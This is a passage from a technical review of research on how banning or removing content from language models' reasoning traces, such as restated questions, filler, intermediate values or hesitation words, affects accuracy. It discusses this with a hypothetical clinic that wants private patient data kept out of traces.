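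Puerto and colleagues' training on rules about format, style and type of reasoning, which made traces more private, led to much larger losses in mathematics. In *Controllable Reasoning Models Are Private Thinkers* (2026) they report results on MathIF without its GSM8K problems, this time applying the rules to the trace as well as to the answer:

| Model | Rules obeyed in the trace | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
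| Qwen 3 8B | 36.70% → 61.97% | 40.96% → 22.89% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 36.17% → 53.11% | 45.03% → 28.01% |

Obedience in the trace correlated negatively with accuracy (−0.65). The training rules did not forbid any information from the question, although a rule such as "use deductive reasoning" can restrict how a model solves a problem. If a developer trained a model to obey a content ban and its accuracy fell by 17 or 18 points, these results would be a reason not to assume right away that the missing content caused the drop.

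Puerto and colleagues warn that their small training set may have caused overfitting, which could explain part of the capability loss. Nearly all of the training data came from GSM8K, whose problems are much easier than most of those in the test. The researchers expect that a larger and more varied training set would reduce the loss.

A second set of trained weights, selected for obedience in the final answer, left accuracy almost unchanged at 40.96% for the 8B model and 45.63% for the 14B model, so fine-tuning did not always harm accuracy. But these weights did not improve obedience in the trace, and they may have changed the model less. To separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of obeying the rule, researchers could train another copy of the model on equally many rewritten traces that follow no special rule. For a content ban, they could train one copy to leave out the target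 content and another to leave out something irrelevant.

### A dispute about output formats

Researchers have disagreed over a similar question, whether models reason worse when they have to answer in a format such as JSON, which arranges text in labelled fields for other software to read. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that such formats reduced accuracy on reasoning tasks, and that stricter enforcement generally reduced it further. One task was to join the last letters of several words. When GPT-3.5 Turbo did this in a mode that enforces JSON, every response put the answer before the reasoning. The reasoning came too late to help, so the loss was due to the order of the fields rather than to JSON itself.

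In November 2024, .txt, the company that develops Outlines, a tool for forcing models to use a given format, published a reply by Kurt titled *Say What You Mean*. Kurt attributed the drop to differences between the prompts. One of the JSON prompts included the instruction that the model "must use the tool" but did not describe a tool or mention JSON. Kurt wrote a new prompt with a worked example and tested it with and without enforcement. Llama 3 8B solved 77% of the last-letter problems with enforcement and 73% without. On GSM8K, it scored 78% with enforced structure and 77% with free text. The company sells this kind of software and Kurt tested only one small model, but the objection to the original comparison is sound, because when two conditions differ in both their prompts and their enforcement, either difference could have caused a drop.

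Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick later separated the two in *The Format Tax* (2026). In six open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it by blocking invalid tokens lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Their first scoring program had also missed correct answers surrounded by formatting, which made the loss look larger. A content ban could cause the same kind of error if the scoring program looks for a number and the answer contains a placeholder. Models recovered most of the lost accuracy when they reasoned freely first and formatted the result afterwards. This remedy would not help with a content ban, because the free reasoning would contain the forbidden text.

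Lee and colleagues found almost no loss from format requests in most of the recent commercial models they tested. According to *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), this is because the tests were too easy. On AIME problems, which are closer to the limit of the model's ability, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 lost 5.3 points when it had to use a structured format. To rule out the prompt's length or detail as the cause, the paper also uses a control prompt that contains the same information as the format instructions but in ordinary prose. A test of content bans needs problems that are similarly hard for the model, since a strong model may have enough spare capacity on easy ones to obey a ban without visible loss.

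## Does restating the question make models more accurate?

Most direct tests add a restatement of the question instead of forbidding the model from writing one. They are still relevant to a ban, because if restating the question helps a model reach its answer, adding a restatement should raise accuracy more than adding the same amount of other text would.

### Sending failed traces back to the question

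The three reasoning models that Hao and colleagues studied usually restated a GSM8K problem before solving it. One of them was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. It reached the right answer in 63.8% of the traces with a restatement and 57.2% of those without. This is weak evidence that restating helps, because the two groups of traces come from different problems, and the problems in one group may be harder.

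Hao and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on problems that the models had got wrong. They took traces without a restatement, cut them off halfway and had the model continue either directly or after they inserted the words "now I need to look back at the question again:". The question, the first half of the trace, the settings and the random seeds were the same in both conditions.

| Share of traces that reached the right answer | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
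|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing directly | 21.34% | 15.85% | 10.56% |
| Continuing after the inserted phrase | 29.27% | 26.22% | 10.56% |

Some traces recovered without the phrase because a model does not always repeat a mistake. The phrase did not help Qwen3-8B-Base, the version of Qwen3-8B from before it was trained to follow instructions and reason. Hao and colleagues conclude that a model needs reasoning training before it can make use of a restatement.

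But the phrase contains no information about the question. It only prompts the model to go back, and the model may then restate the givens or find an error in what it has already written. All these traces came from failed attempts, so there was often an error to find. The base model's result fits either explanation, since a model without instruction training might fail to follow a prompt to recheck just as it fails to follow a prompt to restate. Two more conditions would help separate the explanations, one that inserts "now I need to check my calculation again:" and one that pastes in the question without comment.

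In another experiment, the researchers let the distilled Llama model produce a first chain of reasoning, then added a reminder to look back, followed by the full text of the question. On two sets of competition problems, this combination worked better than an existing method that inserts generic words such as "So" and "Hmm" to keep a model thinking. Interrupting the model therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but the reminder to look back may have contributed to the improvement.

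The gains in the table also apply only to failures. The distilled Llama model got 500 of 1,319 GSM8K problems wrong, so even if the phrase corrected an extra 10.4% of them, accuracy over the whole test would rise by only about 4 points. The rise would be smaller if the phrase sometimes made the model fail on problems it would otherwise solve, which an experiment on failed traces cannot detect.

### Training with and without restatement

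Hao and colleagues also ran a fine-tuning experiment that comes closer to a ban. They had gpt-oss-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, write solutions to the GSM8K training problems, kept those with the right answer, and made two training sets from them. For one set, gpt-oss-120B added an opening that restated the question wherever a solution lacked one, and for the other, it deleted such openings and left the rest of the reasoning unchanged. They then trained copies of three models on each set. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test that the models had not trained on.

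| Model | Test | Before fine-tuning | Trained with restatement | Trained without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GSM8K | 79.4% | 94.2% | 90.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 87.5% | 93.1% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | GSM8K | 67.6% | 78.2% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | MathQA | 31.0% | 58.8% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | MathQA | 49.2% | 53.7% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MathQA | 31.6% | 34.8% | 31.4% |

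On GSM8K, the Qwen models scored 3.4 and 2.8 points higher with restatement, while the Llama model scored 2.3 points lower. Much of the Llama model's drop may be due to answer formatting, because these figures come from strict scoring, which accepts an answer only in the expected form. Under more lenient scoring, the Llama model got 79.7% with restatement and 79.5% without. Hao and colleagues also report gains on a third, harder test, but Qwen3-8B scored only 0.8% on it before fine-tuning, so the scoring program probably failed to recognize most of its answers.

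Qwen3-8B improved from 87.5% (the "before" column) to 90.3% when it trained on solutions without restatement, but it reached 93.1% when it trained on nearly the same solutions with the restatement left in. A developer who saw only the first two numbers could easily miss that the ban led to lower accuracy, and would conclude that it was harmless or even beneficial.

Restatement itself may account for only part of the gain of about 3 points that small models showed on GSM8K. The solutions with restatement were longer, averaging 175 tokens compared with 136, and the researchers did not train another copy on solutions with 39 extra tokens of something else, so the added length may explain some of the gain. The solutions may also have differed in style. The researchers told gpt-oss-120B to repeat the question or parts of it "multiple times throughout your reasoning process" and to think out loud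 naturally, so a model trained on the resulting solutions may have learned to be more talkative and to recheck its work.

### What happens inside the trace

To find out how a restatement affects the reasoning after it, Hao and colleagues split each trace into the restatement e and the rest of the text s. They then compared how probable the model finds s with and without e in front of it:

gap = [log p(s | x, e) − log p(s | x)] ÷ number of tokens in s

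Here x is the question. A positive gap means the restatement makes the later reasoning more probable. The gap averaged 1.14 for correct traces and 1.29 for wrong ones, so restatement made both more probable, with a slightly larger effect on the wrong ones. Hao and colleagues suggest that restatement may strengthen the model's confidence in a flawed line of thought.

A positive gap would be expected with almost any opening, because the model wrote s as a continuation of e, and most passages are less predictable without the paragraph before them. The deleted openings also averaged 219 tokens, while GSM8K questions are only a few sentences long, so the openings probably contained more than a restatement.

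A related measure is the average log-probability per token of the whole trace minus that of the trace without its opening. It was higher for correct traces (2.52) than for wrong ones (2.44). The difference is statistically significant in a statistical model that also controls for the length of the restatement, but it is only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

Hao and colleagues also found that models attend more to the opening of a reasoning trace when the trace is correct. They conclude from this that the restatement anchors the later reasoning.

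Their own breakdown of the traces weakens this conclusion. In the last layer, correct traces without a restatement gave 13.3% of their attention to the opening, while wrong traces with a restatement gave 10.5%. Among correct traces, a restatement raised the figure by only about half a percentage point. Correct answers evidently go with more attention to the opening, whether or not it restates the question. Trace length may explain this, because the opening of a short trace makes up more of the text that later tokens can attend to, and models often write longer traces when they are struggling. The researchers checked that the result does not depend on how many opening tokens they count, but this does not rule out an effect of total trace length.

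### Repeating the question in the prompt

A user can also put the second copy of the question in the prompt, which a ban on reasoning content doesn't affect. In *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023) added "Read the question again:" and a second copy of the question. On GSM8K, the accuracy of text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, rose from 19.5% to 24.8% when it answered directly and from 59.0% to 61.6% when it reasoned step by step. Llama-2-70B gained 7 points with step-by-step reasoning on the same problems but lost nearly 5 on a set of simple addition and subtraction problems. Accuracy was highest with two or three copies of the question and fell with more.

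*EchoPrompt* (Mekala, Razeghi and Singh, 2023) instead had the model write the second copy, with instructions such as "Let's repeat the question and also think step by step." GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.1% to 82.6%. In code-davinci-002, another early OpenAI model, the effect depended heavily on the wording. The model solved 49.3% of the GSM8K problems without any request to restate, 44.6% with "repeat the question" and 51.1% with "reiterate the question." The 6.5-point gap between the two synonyms is larger than many of the gains that researchers attribute to restatement.

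Mekala and colleagues also compared several ways of giving code-davinci-002 a second version of the question. These tests used worked examples in the prompt, so the scores are higher:

| What the model had in front of it | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original question only | 61.1% |
| The original, plus a reworded version that the model wrote itself | 65.9% |
| The original, plus the same kind of rewording supplied in the prompt | 64.2% |
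| The reworded version only | 62.1% |

The rewording helped little without the original, so the gain came mainly from having two versions. It made little difference whether the model wrote the second version or the prompt supplied it. With exact repeats instead of rewordings, the model scored 63.5% when it wrote the copy itself and 63.4% when the copy was in the prompt. If this held for reasoning models, the clinic could forbid restatement in the trace and compensate by repeating the relevant facts in the prompt. However, the evidence comes from one old model, with no ban on what it could write in its reasoning.

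Accuracy fell to 59.9% with five exact repeats of the question, below the score for the original question alone. Mekala and colleagues saw that the model then tended to repeat itself in its reasoning too. Extra tokens alone therefore do not explain the benefit of the first copy.

*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested seven commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in early 2025. When the models answered without reasoning, repeating the whole prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly reduced it. The largest gains came on tasks designed to benefit from a second reading. In one, the model sees a list of 50 names and then has to give the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite got this right 21.3% of the time with one copy of the prompt and 97.3% with two. Padding the prompt with periods to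 the same length did not improve accuracy.

Almost all of this advantage disappeared when the models reasoned step by step. Repetition then significantly improved accuracy in 5 comparisons, reduced it in 1 and made no significant difference in 22. Leviathan and colleagues used a 10% significance level, so chance alone could produce about three significant results in 28 comparisons.

They had expected this, because reasoning often begins by repeating parts of the prompt anyway. On that explanation, the extra copy in the prompt and the copy in the trace serve the same purpose, so a model needs only one. But reasoning could also make a second copy unnecessary in another way. For instance, a model that can count through the list of names one by one has less need to read it twice. A ban on restating could help distinguish these explanations. If the two copies are substitutes, doubling the prompt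 should start to help again under the ban. If reasoning removes the need for any second copy, neither the ban nor the doubling should matter much. Leviathan and colleagues did not combine repetition with a ban, but the experiment would be easy to run.

The effect of repetition also depends on what is repeated. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) reports that repeating only the question, and not the passage with the facts, neither improved nor reduced accuracy in three sets of reading tasks. This is what we would expect if repetition works by letting a model reread the facts with the question in view.

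### Copies compared with meaningless text

A second copy of a question also adds tokens, and tests with filler can show how much of the benefit comes from those alone.

Early results suggested that filler did not help ordinary language models. Pfau and colleagues cite tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with it than without it on question answering and mathematics. But they showed that small transformers can learn to use it. In their main task, the model saw a list of items, each made up of several digits, and had to decide whether there were three items whose digits added up to a multiple of ten in every position. With 12 items, a model that had to answer immediately was right 66% of the time, about the level of guessing, but accuracy rose to 100% with a row of dots before the answer.

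The models learned to use the dots only when their training data also included worked solutions whose steps do not depend on one another. They generally failed when trained on dots alone, or on solutions in which each step builds on the last. Most written reasoning builds step by step in this way, so Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from the dots.

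Later models do benefit. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had models answer mathematics problems with only a number and no reasoning. The prompt contained the problem once, several times, or once followed by filler that counted up from 1 ("1 2 3 ..."). One test set had 907 fairly easy competition problems, with five copies of the problem or filler that counted to 300. The other had generated arithmetic expressions, with ten copies or filler that counted to 100.

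| Model | Problems | One copy | Several copies | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Competition | 45.2% | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Arithmetic | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | Competition | 27.0% | 31.0% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | Arithmetic | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Competition | 46.1–47.1% | 53.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Arithmetic | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% |
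| GPT-4o | Competition | 19.2% | 19.1% | 18.4% |

(Gemini 3 Pro has two baseline scores because it answered the competition problems separately for each comparison.)

For Opus 4.5, meaningless text worked about as well as copies of the problem. Rows of dots and lorem ipsum gave nearly the same result as counting. To check whether the model was just reacting to the prompt's wording, Greenblatt also told it that filler would follow but included none. Accuracy was then 45.8%, almost the same as the baseline. The improvement therefore came from the tokens themselves, so most of the benefit of repetition in this model could come from extra processing.

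For GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, however, the content of the copies seems to matter on arithmetic. Copies of the question raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 8.3 points, while filler raised it by an insignificant 1.2. Gemini 3 Pro gained 15 points from copies and lost 21 from filler. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because Greenblatt chose the number of copies and the amount of filler that had worked best for Anthropic's models, and other amounts might work better for GPT-5.2.

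Filler can also reduce accuracy, as Gemini 3 Pro's result shows. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that Fibonacci numbers improved four-digit multiplication by 1.5 points in Qwen3-235B, an open model, whereas lists of animals, fruits or colours reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Every type of filler helped on a task of counting variables. When filler makes a model much worse, the gap in accuracy between copies and filler overstates how much the copied content helps. Filler left GPT-5.2's arithmetic accuracy roughly unchanged, so its result is better evidence than Gemini 3 Pro's.

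*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that filler tokens helped open models such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, but only when the filler was between the question and the answer. Tokens before the question cannot attend to it, so a model cannot use them to work on the problem.

On the full set of 3,000 arithmetic problems, Opus 4.5 scored 46.2% with one copy of the problem, 55.1% with two, 58.5% with three and 60.4% with ten. The second copy provided 8.9 of the 14.2 points gained. A model needs only one extra copy to read the problem a second time, so the later gains probably come from extra processing.

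Extra processing matters much less in a reasoning trace, however. A model that answers immediately has only the tokens in its prompt, so a few hundred more can help considerably. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens, and banning it from restating a 50-token question removes very few of them. If restatement helped only by adding tokens, the ban would barely reduce capability. Any substantial loss of capability would have to come from losing the restated content.

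Repeating the problem also helps much less than reasoning does. With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems, 45 points more than when it answered immediately. Repeating the problem raised its immediate-answer score by only 6 points.

The oldest model in Greenblatt's tests to benefit measurably from repeated text was Claude 3 Opus, and stronger models generally gained more reliably than weaker ones. Models newer than those in the table, which date from late 2025 or before, can therefore probably use repeated text too. These results don't show that the newer models need the repetition when they reason.

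### Finding the right facts in a long input

The experiments so far used short problems, in which the facts are easy to find, but a patient's record may be thousands of tokens long. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) lengthened GSM8K problems by inserting unrelated essays between the facts and the question. Mistral 7B, a small open model, solved 70.6% of the problems without the essays and 35.5% with about 26,000 tokens of them. When the model first recited the relevant facts and then solved the problem from its recitation, accuracy on the long version rose to 66.7%.

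Much of the gain from reciting probably came from discarding the long input, because the model solved the problem in a new prompt that no longer contained the essays. Another test by Du and colleagues showed that length alone can lower accuracy. They placed the facts directly before the question and put 30,000 blank tokens in front of the facts, and accuracy still fell by up to 17 points for Mistral and 20 for a Llama model. A model that copies a patient's weight into its trace does not discard the long input, because the record stays in its context.

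The experiment avoids this problem when it includes no essays, because there is no long input to discard. In that condition, reciting first raised Mistral's accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2%. The larger GPT-4o gained at most 4 points from the same method on long question-answering tasks.

Restating a long input can also lower accuracy if the model restates the wrong parts. *Copy Less, Ground More* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven reasoning models on arithmetic problems whose facts were scattered among thousands of tokens of similar but irrelevant descriptions. It measured copying as the share of ten-token sequences in the reasoning trace that also occur in the prompt. Every model copied more as the input grew. At 64,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 55% to 64% of the problems when this share was below 40%. Above 40%, its accuracy dropped to 11% and eventually to zero, while its traces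 nearly tripled in length.

A model may copy more because it is already struggling with the problem, so these figures do not prove that copying caused the errors. But the pattern held among problems that need the same number of steps, which makes difficulty a less likely explanation. More tellingly, correct traces copied more of the relevant facts than wrong ones did, and less of everything else. Five of the six other models showed the same pattern.

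Fang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to encourage selective copying, with the reward

reward = accuracy + α · (overlap with relevant facts) − β · (overlap with irrelevant text)

where α and β set the strength of the two incentives. Models trained this way scored up to 4.6 points higher, averaged over five tests, than models trained with a reward for accuracy alone. The comparison does not separate the benefit of copying relevant facts from the benefit of ignoring the rest. Either way, it suggests that the effect of a content ban on long inputs depends on what it covers. For Helen Marsh's dose, a rule against copying her address and family history might make the model slightly more accurate, while a rule against copying her weight would forbid the kind of restatement that went with right answers.

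In some tasks, the trace needs to do little more than restate the right facts. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) examines questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers replaced a model's trace with an equally long summary of the sentences needed for the answer. Compared with the full trace, accuracy stayed within 1.5 points on one set of questions and was 2.2 to 2.7 points higher on another. The researchers used the answer key to help pick the sentences, so the model didn't have to find them itself. A clinic that forbids such a summary in the trace could still put one in the prompt, but someone else would have to know in advance which facts the model will need.

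## Which other parts of written reasoning can be removed without loss?

Besides restated facts, a reasoning trace contains intermediate results, plans, checks, connecting words and remarks such as "wait". A ban on private data can also affect some of this text, such as intermediate results that would reveal a patient's weight. Researchers have tried removing each kind, and the losses range from nothing to nearly all of a model's accuracy.

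### Intermediate values

Adding 586 and 247 takes three steps, one per column. The table shows these steps in two scratchpads. The long one lists the remaining digits and the carry before each step, much like the scratchpads of Nye and colleagues. The short one contains only the result of each step.

| Column | Long scratchpad | Short scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| Ones | 586 + 247, carry 0: 6 + 7 + 0 = 13, write 3, carry 1 | 3, carry 1 |
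| Tens | 58 + 24, carry 1: 8 + 4 + 1 = 13, write 3, carry 1 | 3, carry 1 |
| Hundreds | 5 + 2, carry 1: 5 + 2 + 1 = 8, write 8, carry 0 | 8, carry 0 |
| Answer | 833 | 833 |

In the long scratchpad, the next digits to add are always the last digits of the two numbers on the current line. With the short scratchpad, the model has to find the right column in the original sum. The rewritten digits repeat the input, whereas the carries are new.

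Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, trained a model with about 10.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on sums of up to three digits. They compared both kinds of scratchpad with two formats that have no scratchpad at all:

| Format | What the model writes for 586 + 247 | Training examples needed for 100% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 833 | Never reached (just over 85% with 10,000) |
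| Reversed | 338 | More than 4,000 |
| Short scratchpad | Each digit and carry, then 833 | 2,000 |
| Long scratchpad | Remaining digits, carries and results, then 833 | 1,000 |

When the scratchpad did not restate the digits, the model needed twice as many examples but still learned to add perfectly. Each example contained less than a quarter as much text as one with restated digits, so the model learned from less text in total.

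The reversed format shows that the carries don't need their own line either. After writing the 3 in the ones column, the model can infer the carry, because 3 is smaller than 6 and so 6 + 7 must have passed ten. In the plain format, the model writes the 8 first, so it must already have computed the carry from the columns to the right to get 8 rather than 7. Lee and colleagues also replaced the first two digits of reversed answers with random wrong ones and had the model write the third. The third digit was right 81% of the time and otherwise off by one, as expected from a wrong carry. The model apparently used the digits of its answer as a record of the carries.

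In another test, the researchers filled the short scratchpad with random digits and carries but kept the final answers correct. The model needed more examples but still reached full accuracy, so it must have learned to add without relying on the numbers in the scratchpad. It never reached full accuracy in the plain format, so even the meaningless lines probably helped, perhaps by allowing extra processing.

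Useful steps break a calculation into parts that the model can manage. For 128 − 367, one scratchpad method subtracts column by column and corrects the sign at the end (−300 + 61 = −239). Another compares the two numbers first, swaps them and calculates −(367 − 128). The model did much worse with the second method, mostly because it misjudged which number was larger, a comparison that the first method doesn't require.

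Lee and colleagues also took models that had learned three-digit addition in one format and trained them on four-digit sums in another. Those that had started with the long scratchpad had particular difficulty switching, which the researchers attribute to having to unlearn its rigid, wordy format. A ban could likewise lower accuracy at first merely because the model is used to writing the forbidden text.

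### Equations, words and facts in worked examples

The earliest tests on large language models changed the worked examples in the prompt. Wei and colleagues tried three variations on their eight examples:

- With only an equation before the answer, models improved on problems with one or two steps but hardly at all on GSM8K. For harder problems, they seem to have needed words to get from the question to the right equation.
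- With a row of dots as long as the equation, they did about as well as with no working, although some later models do benefit from filler.
- With the reasoning placed after the answer, they again did about as well as with no working. The text has to come first to be useful.

The exact wording mattered much less. Three people independently wrote solutions to the same examples, and one of them also wrote a terser set. All four sets led to far higher accuracy than prompts without reasoning.

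Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) found that performance depends on the pattern of the examples, and that their facts are largely expendable, according to a summary in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026). Shortened examples used over 20% fewer tokens with minimal loss of accuracy. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) cites Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's paper and one by Boshi Wang and colleagues (2022) as evidence that many sentences in a chain of thought can be removed or changed with limited effect.

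But these results are weak evidence about a content ban. A worked example shows the model how to lay out a solution, while the facts of the new problem come from the question. If the example about Roger's tennis balls contains a wrong number, the model can still copy the right numbers from the question, which a ban would prevent.

Later models have also changed what researchers can test. Since reasoning models need no worked examples, researchers now edit the traces themselves.

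### Letters and digits in a finished trace

Chen and colleagues collected ten traces by GPT-OSS-120B for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025. They masked parts of each finished trace, added the words "Thus, the answer is" and had the model complete the sentence with no room for further reasoning. In some tests they also removed the question from the prompt.

| What they masked in the trace | Accuracy with the question | Accuracy without the question |
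|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.3% | 89.3% |
| All letters | 96.0% | 92.8% |
| The correct answer, wherever it appeared | 73.3% | 63.7% |
| All letters and the correct answer | 68.1% | 18.8% |
| All digits | 0% | 0% |

The 0% for digits is unsurprising, because every AIME answer is a whole number and masking the digits hides it. The rows with only the answer masked are more informative. One problem asks for the sum of all number bases that meet a certain condition. The trace finds two, 21 and 49, and adds them to get 70. With every 70 masked, the model can still add 21 and 49. It got only 4% of the problems right in this test without any trace, so the intermediate values helped it a lot.

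The words in a trace could be removed with little loss as long as the model could read the question. Masking them as well as the answer lowered accuracy by about 5 points when the question was in the prompt and by about 45 points when it was not. The words partly repeat the question, so each can substitute for the other. This supports the habit hypothesis, since a ban on restatement leaves the question in place. The support is only indirect, because masking the letters also removed everything else the model had written in words.

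Mathematics is also an especially favourable case for removing letters from a trace. A trace without letters can't contain a patient's name, so it would be of little use for working out which patient to write to. In a related test, Chen and colleagues shuffled all the words of a trace. DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy on AIME hardly changed (88.7% before and 89.7% after), but its accuracy on programming problems fell from 63.5% to 27.2%.

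### Words such as "wait"

Wang and colleagues blocked 17 words, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "check" and "verify", and the method worked well in three large models. The table shows accuracy before and after blocking, with the change in length in brackets.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 73.3% → 71.3% (−16%) | 66.7% → 68.0% (−31%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 70.0% → 69.3% (−26%) | 59.3% → 62.7% (−23%) |
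| Qwen3-32B | 81.3% → 83.3% (−16%) | 66.7% → 64.4% (−14%) |

These changes in accuracy are small enough that they could be due to chance, because each test has only 30 problems and the models attempted each problem five times. The scoring also favoured shorter traces, because any response that reached the limit of 32,768 tokens before finishing counted as wrong.

The models kept checking their work. On one algebra problem, Qwen3-32B discarded a false solution and tested the remaining one in both original equations without using any of the blocked words. When unrestricted, it had derived essentially the same algebra five times.

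Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. For each token in a trace, they estimated the mutual information between the model's internal vector and the correct answer, which measures how much the vector reveals about that answer. It peaked at no more than about 5% of the tokens, often words such as "So", "Hmm" and "Wait". Blocking such tokens made the models significantly worse at mathematics, while blocking the same number of other tokens at random had little effect.

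They also prove a limit on the probability of error:

error ≤ ½ · [H(y) − I(y; h₁, …, h_T)]

Here H(y) is the uncertainty about the correct answer y before the model starts, and I is the information about y that the vectors h₁ to h_T contain together. The limit applies to the best possible guess from these vectors. A peak at "Wait" lowers the limit only if the vector there adds information about y that the earlier vectors lack, so the theorem does not show that the word itself is necessary.

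Both experimental results can be right, because the experiments differed in several ways:

- **The words.** The information peaks included ordinary connecting words such as "So", "Let", "To" and "Therefore". A model needs words like these to write almost any deduction, whereas most of the words that Wang and colleagues blocked express doubt or announce another attempt.
- **The models.** Most of the models that Qian and colleagues studied had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. Wang and colleagues also found larger losses in smaller Qwen3 models trained on the output of other models. The drop was more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025.
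- **The comparison.** A model may seldom use randomly chosen tokens in the first place, so blocking them would have little effect. A fairer control would block tokens that are equally common in its traces.

The type of model cannot be the whole explanation. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that making "wait", "hmm" and similar words less likely barely reduced the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had also learned from DeepSeek-R1, and that its responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter. But this method only discouraged the words, so the model could still use them when they were especially likely.

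Blocking a word does not always remove it. Qian and colleagues noticed that a model blocked from writing "Wait" sometimes wrote "But wait" instead, and that its accuracy could then partly recover.

Hesitation should help most when the trace contains a mistake. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted unhelpful text into traces and let the models continue. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after a wrong solution raised accuracy considerably, but not to the level the models reached when starting from scratch. The phrase helped much less after text about an unrelated question. A ban on hesitation words could therefore look harmless in a test where the model rarely makes mistakes.

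### Whole sentences

Bogdan and colleagues measured how much individual sentences in a reasoning trace change the final answer. They took ten difficult mathematics problems and, for each, studied one correct and one incorrect trace from a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The traces averaged 144 sentences. GPT-4o labelled each sentence by its function, such as planning, calculating or recalling a fact.

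A simple way to measure a sentence's importance is to make the model answer just before it and again just after it. By this measure, calculations changed the answer most. But the method misses sentences that start a better approach without carrying it out. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20. In sentence 13, it starts converting the number to decimal instead, which leads it to the correct answer, 19. If it has to answer right after sentence 13, it still answers wrong because it hasn't done the conversion yet.

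The researchers therefore developed a method based on resampling, which means having the model write part of the trace again. To find the importance of a sentence S, they

1. kept S and had the model finish the trace 100 times,
2. cut the trace just before S and had the model finish it 100 times from there, beginning with a new sentence T,
3. discarded the traces from step 2 in which T meant much the same as S, and
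4. compared the final answers of the two groups.

importance(S) = D[ answers without S, where T differs from S ‖ answers with S ]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if both groups give the same answers equally often, and it increases as their answers diverge.

| Function of the sentence | Share of all sentences | Importance by resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 15.5% | High |
| Expressing doubt or backtracking | 14.0% | High |
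| Problem set-up, including rephrasing the problem | 2.4% | Moderate to high |
| Calculation | 32.7% | Lower |
| Recalling facts | 20.1% | Lower |
| Stating the final answer | 0.7% | Lowest |

A smaller Llama model showed a similar pattern, with planning and doubt ahead of calculation and fact recall.

The result for problem set-up is weak evidence that restating the question matters. An average trace had only three or four such sentences, and when the model rewrote one, the new sentence usually meant the same thing. Step 3 then discards most of the traces, which makes the estimate unreliable. Restatement is also split across two categories, because "recalling facts" covers details from the problem as well as formulas from memory.

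A sentence can score low even when the model needs its content, because a model that loses one line of a calculation can redo it in the next line and reach the same answer. A ban would prevent it from redoing the calculation. A sentence that misleads the model can also score high, because the method measures any change in the answers, whether or not accuracy falls.

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) describes a test that deletes one step at a time from a finished trace and counts the step as critical if the model then gets the answer wrong. The test can miss critical information that appears more than once. If a trace mentions Marsh's weight twice, deleting either mention leaves the other, so both seem unnecessary, but a ban would remove both.

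Some researchers shorten traces before training other models on them. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that cuts out the middle. In one set of traces, three language models classified the steps by majority vote and found that 14% of those in the opening reformulated the problem, compared with 7% in the middle and 5% at the end. Even if cutting the middle works well, it does not show that models can do without restating the problem, because it keeps the opening, where the share of restatement is highest.

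Cutting written reasoning carelessly can do more harm than removing all of it. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained a model to operate websites by imitating a stronger model, whose passages of reasoning averaged about 1,000 characters.

| Reasoning in the training examples | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Complete | 41.5% |
| None | 33.6% |
| First 500 characters of each passage | 31.0% |
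| First 250 characters of each passage | 26.8% |

The researchers suggest that the model learned to break off mid-thought. Training a model on traces with the personal data cut out could cause a similar problem if the cuts leave sentences that don't make sense.

### Deleting text is not the same as forbidding it

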